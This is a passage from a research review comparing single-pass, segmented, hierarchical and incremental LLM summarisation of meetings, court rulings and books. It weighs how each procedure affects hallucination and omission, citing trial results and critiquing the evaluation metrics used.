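If 2% of the facts in the segment summaries are false, and each of two levels of merging corrupts 1% of the remaining true facts, then 1 − 0.98 × 0.99², or about 4%, of the facts in the final summary are false. Segmenting would therefore be less accurate than a single pass with 3% false facts and more accurate than one with 6%. These rates are illustrative, not measured.

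The procedures in the eight-segment example compare as follows at the same rates. The incremental figure is an average, calculated assuming that each segment contributes the same number of facts and there are no compression calls.

| Procedure | False facts in the final summary |
|---|---|
| Plain concatenation | 2.0% |
| One merge | 3.0% |
| Hierarchical merging, two levels | 4.0% |
| Incremental updating | 5.4% (8.7% for the first segment) |

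The number of rewrites matters more as the transcript gets longer. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026), a study of merging retrieved passages, points out that merging in sequence can rewrite the earliest passage nearly as many times as there are passages. Merging 16 passages in sequence could rewrite the first one 15 times, whereas merging them in pairs, then merging the results in pairs until one remains, takes four rounds.

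In this model, rewriting can only make a summary less faithful, so segmenting can help only if e is lower than the single-pass error rate. This is hard to achieve with a strong model. GPT-5's error rate on OmniCSEval meetings was only 1.8%, and its rate on short chats was higher, so shorter input may not lower it.

Anyone estimating e has to check the segment summaries against the full transcript, or the wrong open-day date would count as correct.

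The formula assumes that m stays the same at every rewrite, but it could plausibly change in either direction. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors will grow faster with repeated summarising, because earlier mistakes influence later summaries. But Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, found that distortion can level off. They had Llama-3.1-8B translate news articles into French and back many times. With almost no randomness in the model's word choices, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. With the most randomness they tried, it kept falling. Merging summaries may behave differently because, unlike translation, it requires the model to leave things out.

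Another assumption, that merging never removes a false fact, is almost certainly wrong. Min and Chen found that only 20.5% of unsupported decisions and to-dos reappeared in the next running summary. But the model kept writing new ones, so each summary still had about four.

Removing false facts could reverse the result. Suppose the segment summaries contain 98 true facts and two false ones. A merge keeps half of the true facts and a fifth of the false ones, and corrupts 1% of the true facts it keeps. About 49 facts remain, of which 0.9 are false on average, so the false share falls from 2% to 1.8%. The share can fall only if merging drops false facts at a higher rate than true ones. Min and Chen don't report how often supported entries reappeared, and many of the unsupported ones were plans, which go out of date.

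The formula also doesn't count omissions, which may be the larger problem with repeated rewriting. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) placed 20 specific project requirements in an 88-turn conversation and had a model summarise it repeatedly, with more work added between rounds. On average, 91% of the requirements survived the first round intact, 62% the second and 46% the third. After the second and third rounds, nearly all the requirements that were not intact had disappeared entirely.

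### Task, model and aggregator noise

Xu and colleagues offer a more general account of when dividing a long input helps. They compare the score that a system actually achieves with the ideal score, and split the ratio into three parts:

$$\frac{\text{actual score}}{\text{ideal score}} = \text{task fidelity} \times \text{aggregator fidelity} \times \text{model fidelity}$$

Task fidelity is the share of the ideal score that remains possible when a perfect joining step receives perfect notes on each segment. It falls below one when the notes can't carry everything the task needs. Aggregator fidelity compares the real joining step with the perfect one when both receive perfect notes. Model fidelity is the share of the remaining score that survives when the real, imperfect notes replace the perfect ones. Xu and colleagues call the corresponding losses task noise, aggregator noise and model noise.

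Suppose a perfect summary scores 100, perfect notes joined perfectly score 95, the real joining step scores 90 with those notes, and the complete system scores 81. The three fidelities are then 95/100, 90/95 and 81/90, or about 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90, and their product is 0.81. In the simpler error model, e corresponds roughly to model noise and m to aggregator noise. The open-day mistake is closer to task noise, because it arises when notes on separate segments don't preserve the connection between those segments.

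Xu and colleagues also prove that dividing the input works better than processing it whole once the input exceeds some length, provided that a single model's losses grow faster than the input and each segment adds only a limited loss. The proof doesn't establish what that length is.

The main test used inputs of 128,000 tokens, split into pieces of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The models were from 2024. The table shows two of the six tasks: summarising books, scored with ROUGE, and working out which character's name is missing from a dialogue script, scored by accuracy.

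| Text given to the model at once | Llama-3.1-70B, books | Llama-3.1-70B, characters | GPT-4o-mini, books | GPT-4o-mini, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 128,000 tokens | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 64,000 tokens | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 8,000 tokens | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Dividing the books into 8,000-token pieces helped Llama considerably and GPT-4o-mini very slightly, while 1,000-token pieces made both worse than a single pass. On the character task, dividing the script never helped, because the clues to a character's identity are spread across many conversations. Most points in a meeting are easy to summarise from a single segment, but a decision that changes an hour later is more like the character task, because the relevant passages are far apart.

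These inputs were also more than ten times as long as an average meeting in OmniCSEval. In another test, GPT-4o had to find a particular number, such as the second smallest, in a long list. Its accuracy was 67% with 1,000 tokens, 69% with 8,000, 62% with 16,000 and 33% with 128,000. If summarising follows a similar pattern, an hour-long meeting is too short for its length to make a single-pass summary much less accurate, even with a 2024 model.

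The number task also shows how the instructions for each segment can limit the joining step. If each model returns only the second-smallest number in its piece, the joining model may never receive the right answer. Xu and colleagues used a planning model to rewrite the instructions so that each model returned the two smallest numbers in its piece, and accuracy improved. Meeting prompts need a similar change. If the prompt for each segment covers only final decisions, the catering summary may leave out "Push it back a week" because it doesn't look like a decision about catering. Including proposed changes in the prompt, with the speaker's exact words where the reference is unclear, lets the joining model compare them with the earlier date.

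## Trials on meetings and other conversations

Most trials that compare ways of dividing a conversation date from 2023 or earlier. Few of them also test summarising the whole conversation in a single pass, because their models usually couldn't process a whole meeting at once. *Segment-level Tree Search for Long Meeting Document Summarization* (Ryu, Do et al., June 2026) is the closest to a direct test on meetings. It had the same models summarise the same QMSum meetings whole and in segments.

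### Whole meetings against fixed-length windows

The two main models were Qwen2.5-7B, from 2024, and Gemma-3-12B, from 2025. Both are small open models that can process an entire QMSum meeting. Each produced summaries in four ways:

- **Single pass:** the model summarises the whole transcript in one step.
- **Single pass with refinement:** the model then revises its own summary.
- **S2:** the model summarises each window once. Software joins the summaries, and the model removes repetition and stock openings such as "This document discusses".
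- **S3:** the model writes five versions of each window's summary and searches for a good combination. It then refines the joined text.

The windows were 2,048 tokens long and overlapped, probably by 256 tokens, which would make about eight windows per meeting. The paper calls the 256 tokens a "stride", which normally means the distance between the starts of neighbouring windows. If it meant that here, an average meeting would need nearly 50 windows, yet the S3 summaries have only about 23 sentences.

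S3 uses Monte Carlo tree search, a way of exploring sequences of choices by trying some of them and concentrating on the promising ones. In each attempt, the program picks one version for every window and joins them. The model rates the result from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and software converts the average into a reward between −1 and 1. When choosing among versions it has already tried, the program takes the one with the highest value of:

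$$Q + \sqrt{\frac{\log(N + 1)}{n + 1}}$$

Q is the average reward of earlier attempts that used this version, n is the number of those attempts, and N is the number of attempts that reached this point in the sequence. The second term is larger for versions that the program has rarely tried. After seven attempts, a version used once with a reward of 0.6 scores 1.62, and one used six times with an average reward of 0.7 scores 1.25, so the program tries the first version again. Eight windows with five versions each allow 390,625 combinations, and the program rates at most 30 of them because it makes 30 attempts.

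Ryu and colleagues scored the final summaries with G-Eval, whose consistency criterion is the closest to faithfulness.

| Model and procedure | Consistency | Relevance | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, single pass | 4.22 | 4.36 | 0.287 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, single pass with refinement | 4.18 | 4.34 | 0.285 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, S2 | 4.33 | 4.55 | 0.174 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, S3 | 4.43 | 4.65 | 0.148 |
| Gemma-3-12B, single pass | 4.31 | 4.41 | 0.254 |
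| Gemma-3-12B, single pass with refinement | 4.27 | 4.48 | 0.242 |
| Gemma-3-12B, S2 | 4.66 | 4.83 | 0.152 |
| Gemma-3-12B, S3 | 4.68 | 4.83 | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, single pass | 4.43 | 4.58 | 0.256 |
| Human reference summaries | 3.00 | 2.87 | – |

Segmenting raised consistency for both models. The refinement step doesn't explain the gain, because refining a single-pass summary lowered consistency slightly. For Gemma, plain window summaries produced 0.35 of the 0.37 gain, and the search added only 0.02. For Qwen2.5-7B, the search added 0.10. But when Ryu and colleagues generated the five versions by a different method, S3 scored 4.36 for consistency, only 0.03 above S2.

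S2 also provides cleaner evidence than S3. S3 selects summaries for the same four qualities that the judge later scores, so its results may partly reflect selection for what judges reward. The paper doesn't name the model that produced the G-Eval scores, so we can't tell how similar those scores are likely to be to the ratings used for selection.

### Why the gain may not mean fewer false statements

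With S3, Qwen2.5-7B wrote summaries averaging 487 words, three times as long as its single-pass summaries (163 words). To keep the number of false statements per summary the same, S3 would have to cut false statements per word by two thirds. The rise in score from 4.22 to 4.43 on a five-point scale doesn't show whether it did.

Ryu and colleagues give no length for the S2 summaries, but they were probably long too, because their ROUGE-1 scores fell nearly as far as those of S3. The human references average only 65 words. The usual version of ROUGE-1 penalises extra words, so a 487-word summary that contained every word of a 65-word reference would score only about 0.23, which is lower than the single-pass summaries scored. The low ROUGE scores are therefore weak evidence of the quality of the segmented summaries.

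Length could also have affected the judge's scores. The human references, by far the shortest summaries, received only 3.00 for consistency. Ryu and colleagues consider these references low in quality, and some may contain mistakes. But a short summary by someone who has read the transcript seems unlikely to be so much less accurate than the output of a 7-billion-parameter model. The judge may have given lower scores to summaries that left things out, or higher scores to those written in the style of a language model. A higher consistency score could therefore come from more detail instead of fewer errors. A single-pass arm with a prompt for about 490 words would have helped separate these effects.

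The differences are also small for a test set of this size. Laskar and colleagues found 37 general summaries in the QMSum test set. Over 37 summaries, Qwen2.5-7B's gain of 0.11 from plain segmenting equals one extra point on about four. Gemma's gain of 0.35 equals one extra point on about 13, which is harder to attribute to chance, but Ryu and colleagues report no confidence intervals for either gain.

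They also grouped the meetings by length, in 5,000-token steps. The single-pass summaries by Qwen2.5-7B became less relevant as meetings got longer, while the S3 summaries stayed about the same, so the gap was widest for the longest meetings. This analysis did not cover consistency. On transcripts of more than 10,000 tokens, the single-pass summaries were less than 1% as long as the source, so the model was probably leaving out more of the important points. That would fit OmniCSEval's results, where omissions were a far bigger problem than hallucinations on meetings.

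The trial used only fixed-length windows, so it did not test topic segmentation. It gives moderate evidence that small models write better-rated summaries of long meetings when the models process the transcript in pieces, and weak evidence that those summaries contain fewer hallucinations. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 matched S3's consistency in a single pass, with summaries half as long, so a larger model may get much of the same benefit without segmenting.

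### Dividing the work instead of the transcript

A year earlier, another system had reported a much larger drop in hallucination without cutting the transcript. Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE*, describe FRAME, which has GPT-4o write a summary in four stages:

1. GPT-4o extracts facts from the transcript, each with the context needed to understand it, and checks them against the transcript.
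2. It labels each fact as a decision, action item, insight or background, scores its relevance from 1 to 10, and combines facts that overlap. About 40% of the facts remain.
3. It arranges the most relevant facts in an outline.
4. It turns the outline into prose, using only the extracted facts, and reviews the draft.

In the school meeting, the first stage might turn Lena's "I'll ring on Monday" into a statement that Lena will ring the builder, with a note that the call is about the roof. A later stage then does not have to infer what the call is for.

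The researchers tested FRAME on meetings from QMSum and from FAME, a collection of meetings simulated with language models. They scored the summaries with MESA, an LLM judge from the same research group. MESA detects eight kinds of error and rates how much they damage the summary, with 5 the worst rating. The table gives median ratings, and lower is better.

| System | Hallucination, QMSum | Omission, QMSum | Hallucination, FAME | Omission, FAME |
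|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, single pass | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, single pass | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| FRAME with GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These differences are large, but they don't show how many statements were false, since one serious invention could get a worse rating than several trivial ones. FRAME's hallucination ratings on QMSum also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.75, so a median of 1 doesn't mean nearly every summary was accurate. The single-pass scores came from an earlier paper, so the comparison is less reliable than if the researchers had produced and scored both sets of summaries together. Human raters compared only ways of personalising summaries for a particular reader, so no human ratings confirm the drop in hallucination.

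GPT-4o also reviews FRAME's drafts before the judge scores them, which could favour FRAME if the reviewer and the judge look for similar faults. This probably had little effect, because removing the review and revision made the summaries only slightly less coherent and left the other ratings unchanged. Removing the check on the extracted facts made no measurable difference, and only 8 of 150 facts had needed correction.

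Combining stages did much more harm. When the researchers put all four stages into one prompt, or merged some of them, the omission rating rose from 1 to 4. A version that extracted and scored the facts in one step got the worst hallucination rating, 5. Kirstein and colleagues conclude that the model needs to identify the facts before rating their importance.

Segmentation can't explain any of this gain, because none of FRAME's stages divides the transcript, which fits entirely in GPT-4o's 128,000-token window. A trial could add segmentation by extracting facts from each segment and writing the summary from the full list, but it would need to compare this with a version that extracts facts from the whole transcript.

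### Earlier trials that compared chunks with longer inputs

Laskar and colleagues compared their 2,500-word chapters with a summary of only the first 2,500 words. This is a test of truncation, not of single-pass summarisation. They joined the chapter summaries unchanged, had the model rewrite them into coherent text, or had it summarise them again. These are the ROUGE-1 scores for GPT-4, on a scale of 0 to 100:

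| Procedure | QMSum | AMI | ICSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 2,500 words only | 33.4 | 32.6 | 20.4 |
| Chapter summaries joined | 27.6 | 39.4 | 34.5 |
| Chapter summaries rewritten | 30.1 | 39.8 | 36.4 |
| Chapter summaries summarised again | 32.1 | 30.0 | 21.8 |
| Average length of the human reference | 108 words | 292 words | 454 words |

On QMSum, GPT-4 scored highest when it received less than a quarter of an average meeting. Laskar and colleagues suggest that the references may favour the opening of each meeting. The length of the references probably matters too, because the procedures that should produce longer summaries did better on AMI and ICSI, where the references are longer. On ICSI, summarising the chapter summaries scored hardly better than summarising less than a fifth of the transcript. These scores can't show whether the chapters reduced hallucination. They mostly suggest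 that a summary does well on ROUGE when it is about as long as the reference.

Kmječ and Bojar (2023), in *Team Iterate @ AutoMin 2023*, came closer to comparing chunks with whole meetings. They divided transcripts into chunks of about 512 tokens, summarised each one with BART and joined the results. They also used LED, a related model that accepts 16,384 tokens, enough for most of their transcripts. LED generated its first point from the whole transcript, its second from the transcript without the first 1,024 tokens, and so on. BART did slightly better on the development set, where its summaries contained 37% of the reference's words and LED's contained 33%.

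The chunks may not have caused this difference, because BART had been trained to condense news articles into one sentence and to summarise chats, whereas LED had been trained on scientific papers and chats. The researchers also read some of the summaries and found LED's less concise and often uninformative, but they didn't count unsupported statements.

Kmječ and Bojar trained BART to update a summary incrementally, writing the next point from a chunk and the previous two points. It repeated earlier points in an endless loop, and so did LED. Kmječ and Bojar blame the training data, in which many points, such as the purpose of the meeting, couldn't be worked out from a single chunk. Current LLMs can update a summary without such training, so this failure is weak evidence of how well they would do it.

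### Topic cuts against cuts by length

*Action-Item-Driven Summarization of Long Meeting Transcripts* comes closest to a fair comparison between splitting transcripts by topic and splitting them into fixed-length windows. It used BART to summarise AMI meetings split in four different ways, with the rest of the procedure unchanged. The main measure was BERTScore, which uses embeddings to compare the meaning of the words in a summary with those in a human-written reference.

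| Cuts | BERTScore | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of tokens | 63.41 | 38.14 |
| Whole turns, up to a token limit | 64.77 | 38.93 |
| Topic change, comparing each turn with the previous turn | 63.91 | 38.49 |
| Topic change, comparing each turn with the whole segment | 64.48 | 38.92 |

Both topic methods beat plain windows, but avoiding cuts in the middle of a turn worked even better. The topic methods also kept turns whole, which could explain their entire advantage. BERTScore fell by more than one point when a more sensitive setting made the topic method cut more often.

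The paper describes the summaries from its three new methods as more truthful, but neither ROUGE nor BERTScore measures truthfulness. Both scores would probably change little if a summary assigned Tom's task to Lena. The trial supports cutting the transcript between turns, at least for a model that can process only 1,024 tokens at a time, but it gives no reason to expect that cutting by topic reduces hallucination.

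With an early LLM, a topic-based method scored lower than filling each prompt with as much of the transcript as would fit. Sándor (2023) compared the two in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Meeting Summarization*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, using gpt-3.5-turbo with a window of about 4,000 tokens. Filling the window took an average of 2.3 prompts for an AMI meeting and 4.6 for an ICSI meeting. The topic-based method used latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which identifies topics statistically from words that tend to occur together. On AMI, the BERTScore was 61.5 for filled windows and 59.8 for LDA. On ICSI, the scores were 58.1 and 56.9. ROUGE-1 scores were also higher for filled windows on both collections.

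But LDA assigned each turn to a topic, and the program collected the turns on that topic from anywhere in the meeting instead of cutting the conversation into segments. If Priya asks about the roof and Lena answers "Monday, I think", the answer doesn't mention the roof and could easily end up under another topic. The windows prompt also asked for detailed paragraphs, while the topic prompt asked for two or three sentences. The thesis is therefore evidence against sorting turns by vocabulary, but not against cutting where the subject changes.

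While Sándor was working on the thesis, OpenAI released a version of gpt-3.5-turbo with a context window of about 16,000 tokens, enough for an average AMI meeting. Sándor writes that early results with this model suggested that segmentation has benefits beyond fitting the transcript within the input limit, but gives no figures.

In 2021, Li and colleagues found a larger advantage for cuts based on content. Their program grouped neighbouring sentences within a speaker's turn if they referred to the same person or thing. They summarised seven podcasts and interviews with PEGASUS, an older summarisation model, and scored how similar each summary was in meaning to its piece of transcript. Summaries of the content-based pieces scored 0.83, compared with 0.68 for 60-word pieces. The pieces were only a few sentences long, so the result is weak evidence about where to divide an hour-long meeting.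 The score also doesn't measure hallucination, because a sentence can score as very similar to its source while stating the opposite.

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a speaker said that people often claim there is no Black or Latin talent for certain roles, then rejected the claim. The summary reported that there was no such talent. Li and colleagues blame the fixed cuts for putting different topics in the same piece. But the claim and its rejection are about the same subject, so cutting by topic could easily have left them together, and the model could still have made the same mistake.

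The researchers also noticed that a version of PEGASUS trained on BBC news invented details in almost every summary, including a journalist whom nobody had mentioned, but they didn't count these inventions. In a later test, ten people rated 556 short summaries produced with the content-based cuts. They judged 75.9% understandable and consistent with the audio, and 71.4% free of grammatical errors and errors of meaning. The researchers had no equivalent ratings for fixed cuts, so these figures show that many errors remained but not whether the content-based cuts had prevented any.

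### What people and judges preferred at AutoMin

AutoMin is a series of competitions in which teams build systems to write minutes of the same meetings. Its English project meetings come from a collection called ELITR and average about 6,600 words. In 2023, people rated the minutes for adequacy (how well they covered the main topics) and relevance (how far they avoided unimportant material), among other qualities. They did not rate hallucination separately.

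In *Team Zoom @ AutoMin 2023*, Schneider and Turchi (2023) entered a BART model that summarised topic segments. They trained it on segment summaries written by GPT-3.5. Kmječ and Bojar entered a BART model that summarised 512-token chunks, and the organisers added GPT-4, which received each meeting in a single prompt. In 2025, the organisers rescored the same minutes with a newer GPT-4 judge. All scores below are out of 5.

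| System | Adequacy, people | Relevance, people | Adequacy, 2025 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom's BART, topic segments joined | 4.6 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Zoom's BART, joined summaries condensed | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| Kmječ and Bojar's BART, 512-token chunks | 4.1 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4, single prompt | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

Human raters found the topic-based minutes as complete as GPT-4's and more complete than the minutes from fixed chunks. This is the best result for splitting by topic in any of these trials, but Zoom's model also had extra training on GPT-3.5 summaries, which could explain the difference. Schneider and Turchi write that splitting by topic led to better summaries than splitting by length, but they give no figures for that comparison.

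Condensing the joined summaries from an average of 616 words to 118 removed much of the detail that the segment summaries had preserved, and adequacy fell from 4.6 to 3.3. Schneider and Turchi also warn that the condensed version often puts sentences from different segments side by side, which could suggest connections that nobody made in the meeting.

In *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge*, Shinde, Besacier and colleagues (2025) compared a GPT-based judge's scores with the 2023 human ratings, meeting by meeting. The judge rated GPT-4's minutes far above Zoom's, though people had found them equally adequate. Its scores had a correlation with the human ratings of only 0.17 for adequacy and 0.13 for relevance, lower than for ROUGE-1. They think GPT-based judges tend to favour the style of GPT models.

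The judge could detect gross errors. The organisers had accidentally attached 45 of 91 sets of parliamentary minutes to the wrong meetings, and the judge scored those much lower. But recognising minutes of a different meeting is much easier than ranking two reasonable summaries of the same one. Ryu and colleagues used a different prompt and possibly a different judge, so these correlations don't apply directly to their trial, but they are still a reason to be cautious about a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 in an LLM's overall rating.

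The 2025 competition did not test segmentation, because the only team that entered the minuting task did not divide the meetings by speaker or topic. The team used older summarisation models that it had trained to avoid names missing from the source. On the project meetings, its best model wrote about 36 words per meeting and scored 1.1 out of 5 for adequacy. Shinde and colleagues had no funding for new human ratings and did not score hallucination, so the result doesn't show whether the training worked.

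### The trials side by side

Only the trials by Ryu and colleagues and by Kirstein and colleagues measured anything close to hallucination for both procedures they compared, and each relied on an LLM's overall ratings. No trial below uses the same model to compare summarizing in a single pass, in fixed windows and by topic. None checks the summaries fact by fact or uses a model from 2026.

| Trial | Models and material | Comparison | Measure | Hallucination scored? | Result |
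|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2021 | PEGASUS; podcasts and interviews | Content-based cuts and 60-word pieces | Similarity to the transcript | No | 0.83 for content-based cuts, 0.68 for 60-word pieces |
| Laskar and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 and others; QMSum, AMI, ICSI | 2,500-word chapters and the first 2,500 words only | ROUGE, BERTScore | No | With GPT-4, joined chapters scored higher on AMI and ICSI, lower on QMSum |
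| *Action-Item-Driven Summarization of Long Meeting Transcripts*, 2023 | BART; AMI | Topic cuts, whole turns and plain windows | ROUGE, BERTScore | No | Whole turns did best, plain windows worst |
| Sándor, 2023 | gpt-3.5-turbo; AMI, ICSI | Turns grouped by LDA topic and plain windows | ROUGE, BERTScore | No | Plain windows did better |
| Kmječ and Bojar, 2023 | BART and LED; ELITR | 512-token chunks (BART) and long inputs (LED) | ROUGE, BERTScore, informal reading | No | Chunks did slightly better |
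| Schneider and Turchi, 2023 | BART and GPT-4; ELITR | Topic cuts (BART) and a single prompt (GPT-4) | Human ratings, ROUGE | No | Equal adequacy; GPT-4 more relevant |
| Kirstein and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o; QMSum, FAME | Facts extracted first and a single pass, both without cuts | LLM ratings of error severity | Yes | Median hallucination fell from 3 to 1 on QMSum and from 4 to 1 on FAME |
| Ryu and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B; QMSum | Overlapping fixed windows and a single pass | G-Eval | Only within the consistency rating | Plain segmenting raised consistency from 4.22 to 4.33 (Qwen) and from 4.31 to 4.66 (Gemma) |

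## Trials on books, court files and articles

Trials on written texts test whether segmenting improves accuracy more directly than most of the meeting trials. In three of them, the same models summarised the same texts whole and in pieces, and the researchers scored both versions for accuracy. Summaries merged from pieces were usually no more faithful than single-pass summaries, and often less faithful. However, none of the texts are conversations, and most of the scores are automatic.

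### Sets of short documents

Wan and colleagues used inputs about as long as a meeting transcript or shorter. GPT-4o summarised inputs from five collections of news and scientific texts, with average lengths of about 800 to 7,600 words per collection. Each input had five documents or sections, or ten in one collection. All of them fit easily in GPT-4o's context window, so segmenting was optional. The researchers compared a plain prompt containing the whole input with hierarchical merging (either two summaries at a time or all at once) and incremental updating. They also had GPT-4o summarise the whole input several times, with the documents in a different order each time, and combine the summaries.

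All three alternatives produced less faithful summaries than the plain prompt on every collection. In the last procedure, each summary came from the complete input, so GPT-4o was never missing context, but combining the summaries still lowered faithfulness. Rewriting summaries therefore seems to reduce faithfulness somewhat by itself, which helps to explain the results. However, five documents have 120 possible orders, and combining that many summaries is harder than an ordinary merge.

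With incremental updating, GPT-4o tended either to keep its existing summary or to focus on the newest document. The final summary therefore drew mainly on the first and last documents. A running summary of a meeting could underrepresent the middle items in the same way.

The scoring may exaggerate the loss. MiniCheck checked sentences against one document at a time, so a true sentence that combines facts from two documents can score badly, and merging could easily produce more such sentences. The researchers add that they did not tune the prompts rigorously, and they show the results as graphs without average scores, so the size of the loss is unclear. The same result on five collections is unlikely to be chance, but a bias in the scoring could have affected all five.

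### Court rulings as long as a meeting

In *CourtPressGER*, Nagl, Elganayni and colleagues (2025) had models turn rulings by Germany's highest courts into press releases. The rulings average 10,810 tokens, about the same as the meetings in OmniCSEval. Three models wrote press releases both from whole rulings and by hierarchical merging. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the results from 1 to 10. Three people, including a licensed German attorney, also ranked the press releases for 14 rulings from 1 (best) to 11 (worst), without knowing which system had written them.

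| Model | Factual rating, whole | Factual rating, merged | Completeness, whole | Completeness, merged | Human rank, whole | Human rank, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.39 | 8.11 | 7.16 | 7.09 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.17 | 7.34 | 6.87 | 6.36 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.96 | 5.54 | 5.71 | 4.97 | 5.4 | 6.9 |

Merging made every score worse, and it hurt the weaker models most. The factual rating fell by 0.28 points for GPT-4o, 0.83 for Llama and 1.42 for Mistral. This is surprising if small models most need shorter inputs. A small model may make fewer mistakes on a short segment, but it probably also makes more when it merges. Nagl and colleagues write that merging enables smaller models to produce reasonably good summaries, but the only small model they tested both ways did better when given the whole ruling.

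The factual rating is an overall impression, not a count of false statements. Claude also wrote the prompts for the press releases, which could have influenced its ratings, though both procedures used the same prompts. The human ranking is consistent with these ratings but covers overall quality, and the researchers warn that 14 rulings are too few for statistical conclusions. They also used two older automatic measures of factual consistency. QAGS scores were better with the whole ruling for all three models, while FactCC scores showed almost no difference. Both measures were designed for English, so the researchers give them little weight.

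### Inputs above 100,000 tokens

Ou and Lapata tested much longer texts. They used 151 sets of US court documents, averaging 156,447 tokens, and 194 recent books, averaging 133,246. The models were the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. For hierarchical merging, they cut each text into segments of 8,000 tokens, or about 20 segments for an average court file and 17 for an average book.

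The single-pass summaries did not always cover the whole text, because Llama 3.1 accepts at most 128,000 tokens and the researchers cut longer inputs to fit. This cut removed nearly a fifth of an average court file and about 4% of an average book.

Two of the measures, AlignScore and SummaC, compare a summary with its source. AlignScore uses a trained model to estimate how well the source supports the summary, checking long sources in chunks. SummaC checks whether sentences in the summary follow from sentences in the source, then combines the results into one score.

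PRISMA instead compares the summary with one written by an expert. GPT-4o-mini splits both summaries into atomic facts and calculates two shares. Precision (P) is the share of the model's facts that the expert summary supports, and recall (R) is the share of the expert's facts that the model's summary supports. The score is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{PRISMA} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The 8-billion-parameter model's single-pass summaries of court files had a precision of 50.3% and a recall of 37.1%, for an F1 score of 42.7%. Precision differs from faithfulness because including a true fact that the expert left out lowers precision.

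| Model and material | AlignScore, single pass | AlignScore, merged | SummaC, single pass | SummaC, merged | PRISMA, single pass | PRISMA, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, court files | 79.3 | 72.9 | 40.9 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 45.5 |
| 8B, books | 60.7 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 38.7 | 33.2 | 37.8 |
| 70B, court files | 77.6 | 76.3 | 43.5 | 43.4 | 41.5 | 48.2 |
| 70B, books | 57.9 | 57.8 | 38.4 | 39.1 | 35.2 | 42.2 |

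Measured by AlignScore, merging made the small model's summaries less faithful and barely affected the large model's. This matches the German rulings, where the smallest model also lost the most. But SummaC scores hardly changed for either model, so the evidence for a loss comes from only one of the two measures.

Agreement with the expert summaries rose in all four comparisons. Truncation probably explains part of this for the court files, because a model that never receives the end of a case can't report how it ended. It explains less of the gain on books, which lost little text on average. Merging may have helped the models cover more of what the experts considered important. Truncation should matter less for AlignScore, since a summary of the first 128,000 tokens can be entirely faithful to that text.

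### Supplying source passages at each merge

The same study tried to prevent merging errors by giving the model original sentences along with the summaries. The version that worked best has four steps:

1. Llama summarises each 8,000-token segment.
2. A separate extractive program copies up to 20 important sentences from the same segment.
3. At each merge, Llama receives the summaries and the copied sentences. The prompt tells it to base the content on the summaries and use the sentences only for proofreading.
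4. The program selects again from the copied sentences, so that the next merge also has original wording to check against.

For the 8-billion model, this raised AlignScore on court files from 72.9 to 79.4, level with a single pass. On books it rose only from 55.8 to 57.2, still below the single-pass score of 60.7. PRISMA scores were higher than with plain merging in all four comparisons.

Ou and Lapata also checked the 70-billion model's summaries of one novel by hand, claim by claim.

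| Procedure | Claims | Correct | Contradicted by the book | Not in the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 25 | 15 (60.0%) | 5 | 5 |
| Hierarchical merging | 44 | 26 (59.1%) | 12 | 6 |
| Merging with extracted passages | 33 | 24 (72.7%) | 6 | 3 |

The single-pass and merged summaries were almost equally accurate per claim, but the merged one was longer and contained 18 unsupported claims, against 10 in the single-pass summary. Supplying passages gave the best result, but a gap of about 13 percentage points between samples this small could easily be chance, and all the claims concern one book.

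Some of the mistakes resemble those in meeting summaries. Two of the single-pass summary's unsupported claims were comments on the story, such as the remark that it keeps readers guessing until the end. The merged summary contains two statements that the outcome of an investigation into a police officer was unclear, followed by an account of the police chief killing that officer in a shootout. The earlier claim may well have been accurate for its segment but, like the original date of the open day, it stayed in the merged summary after later events had made it out of date.

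The researchers also tried merging the copied sentences without the summaries. Only 48.8% of the claims in the resulting summary of the novel were correct, the worst result in the hand check. One sentence described the police chief, the novel's hero, as "a significant threat to women everywhere". Yet this method's average AlignScore on books was 59.7, higher than for a single pass, plain merging or merging with supporting passages. AlignScore may be high for summaries that stay close to the source's wording but misrepresent its meaning. If so, the drop in the small model's AlignScore is weaker evidence against plain merging than it appears, though one novel is too little evidence to tell how often the measure fails.

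### Readers' judgements of merged book summaries

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) collected human labels on a larger scale in *FABLES*. They recruited 14 people who had already read one or more of 26 recent novels for pleasure. Five models summarised each book by hierarchical merging, and GPT-4 split the summaries into claims. The readers checked all 3,158 claims against the books and commented on each summary as a whole.

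| Model | Segment size in tokens | Claims rated faithful | Summaries criticised for chronology | Summaries criticised for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 50.0% | 84.6% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 61.5% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 46.2% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 36.0% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 33.3% | 52.0% |

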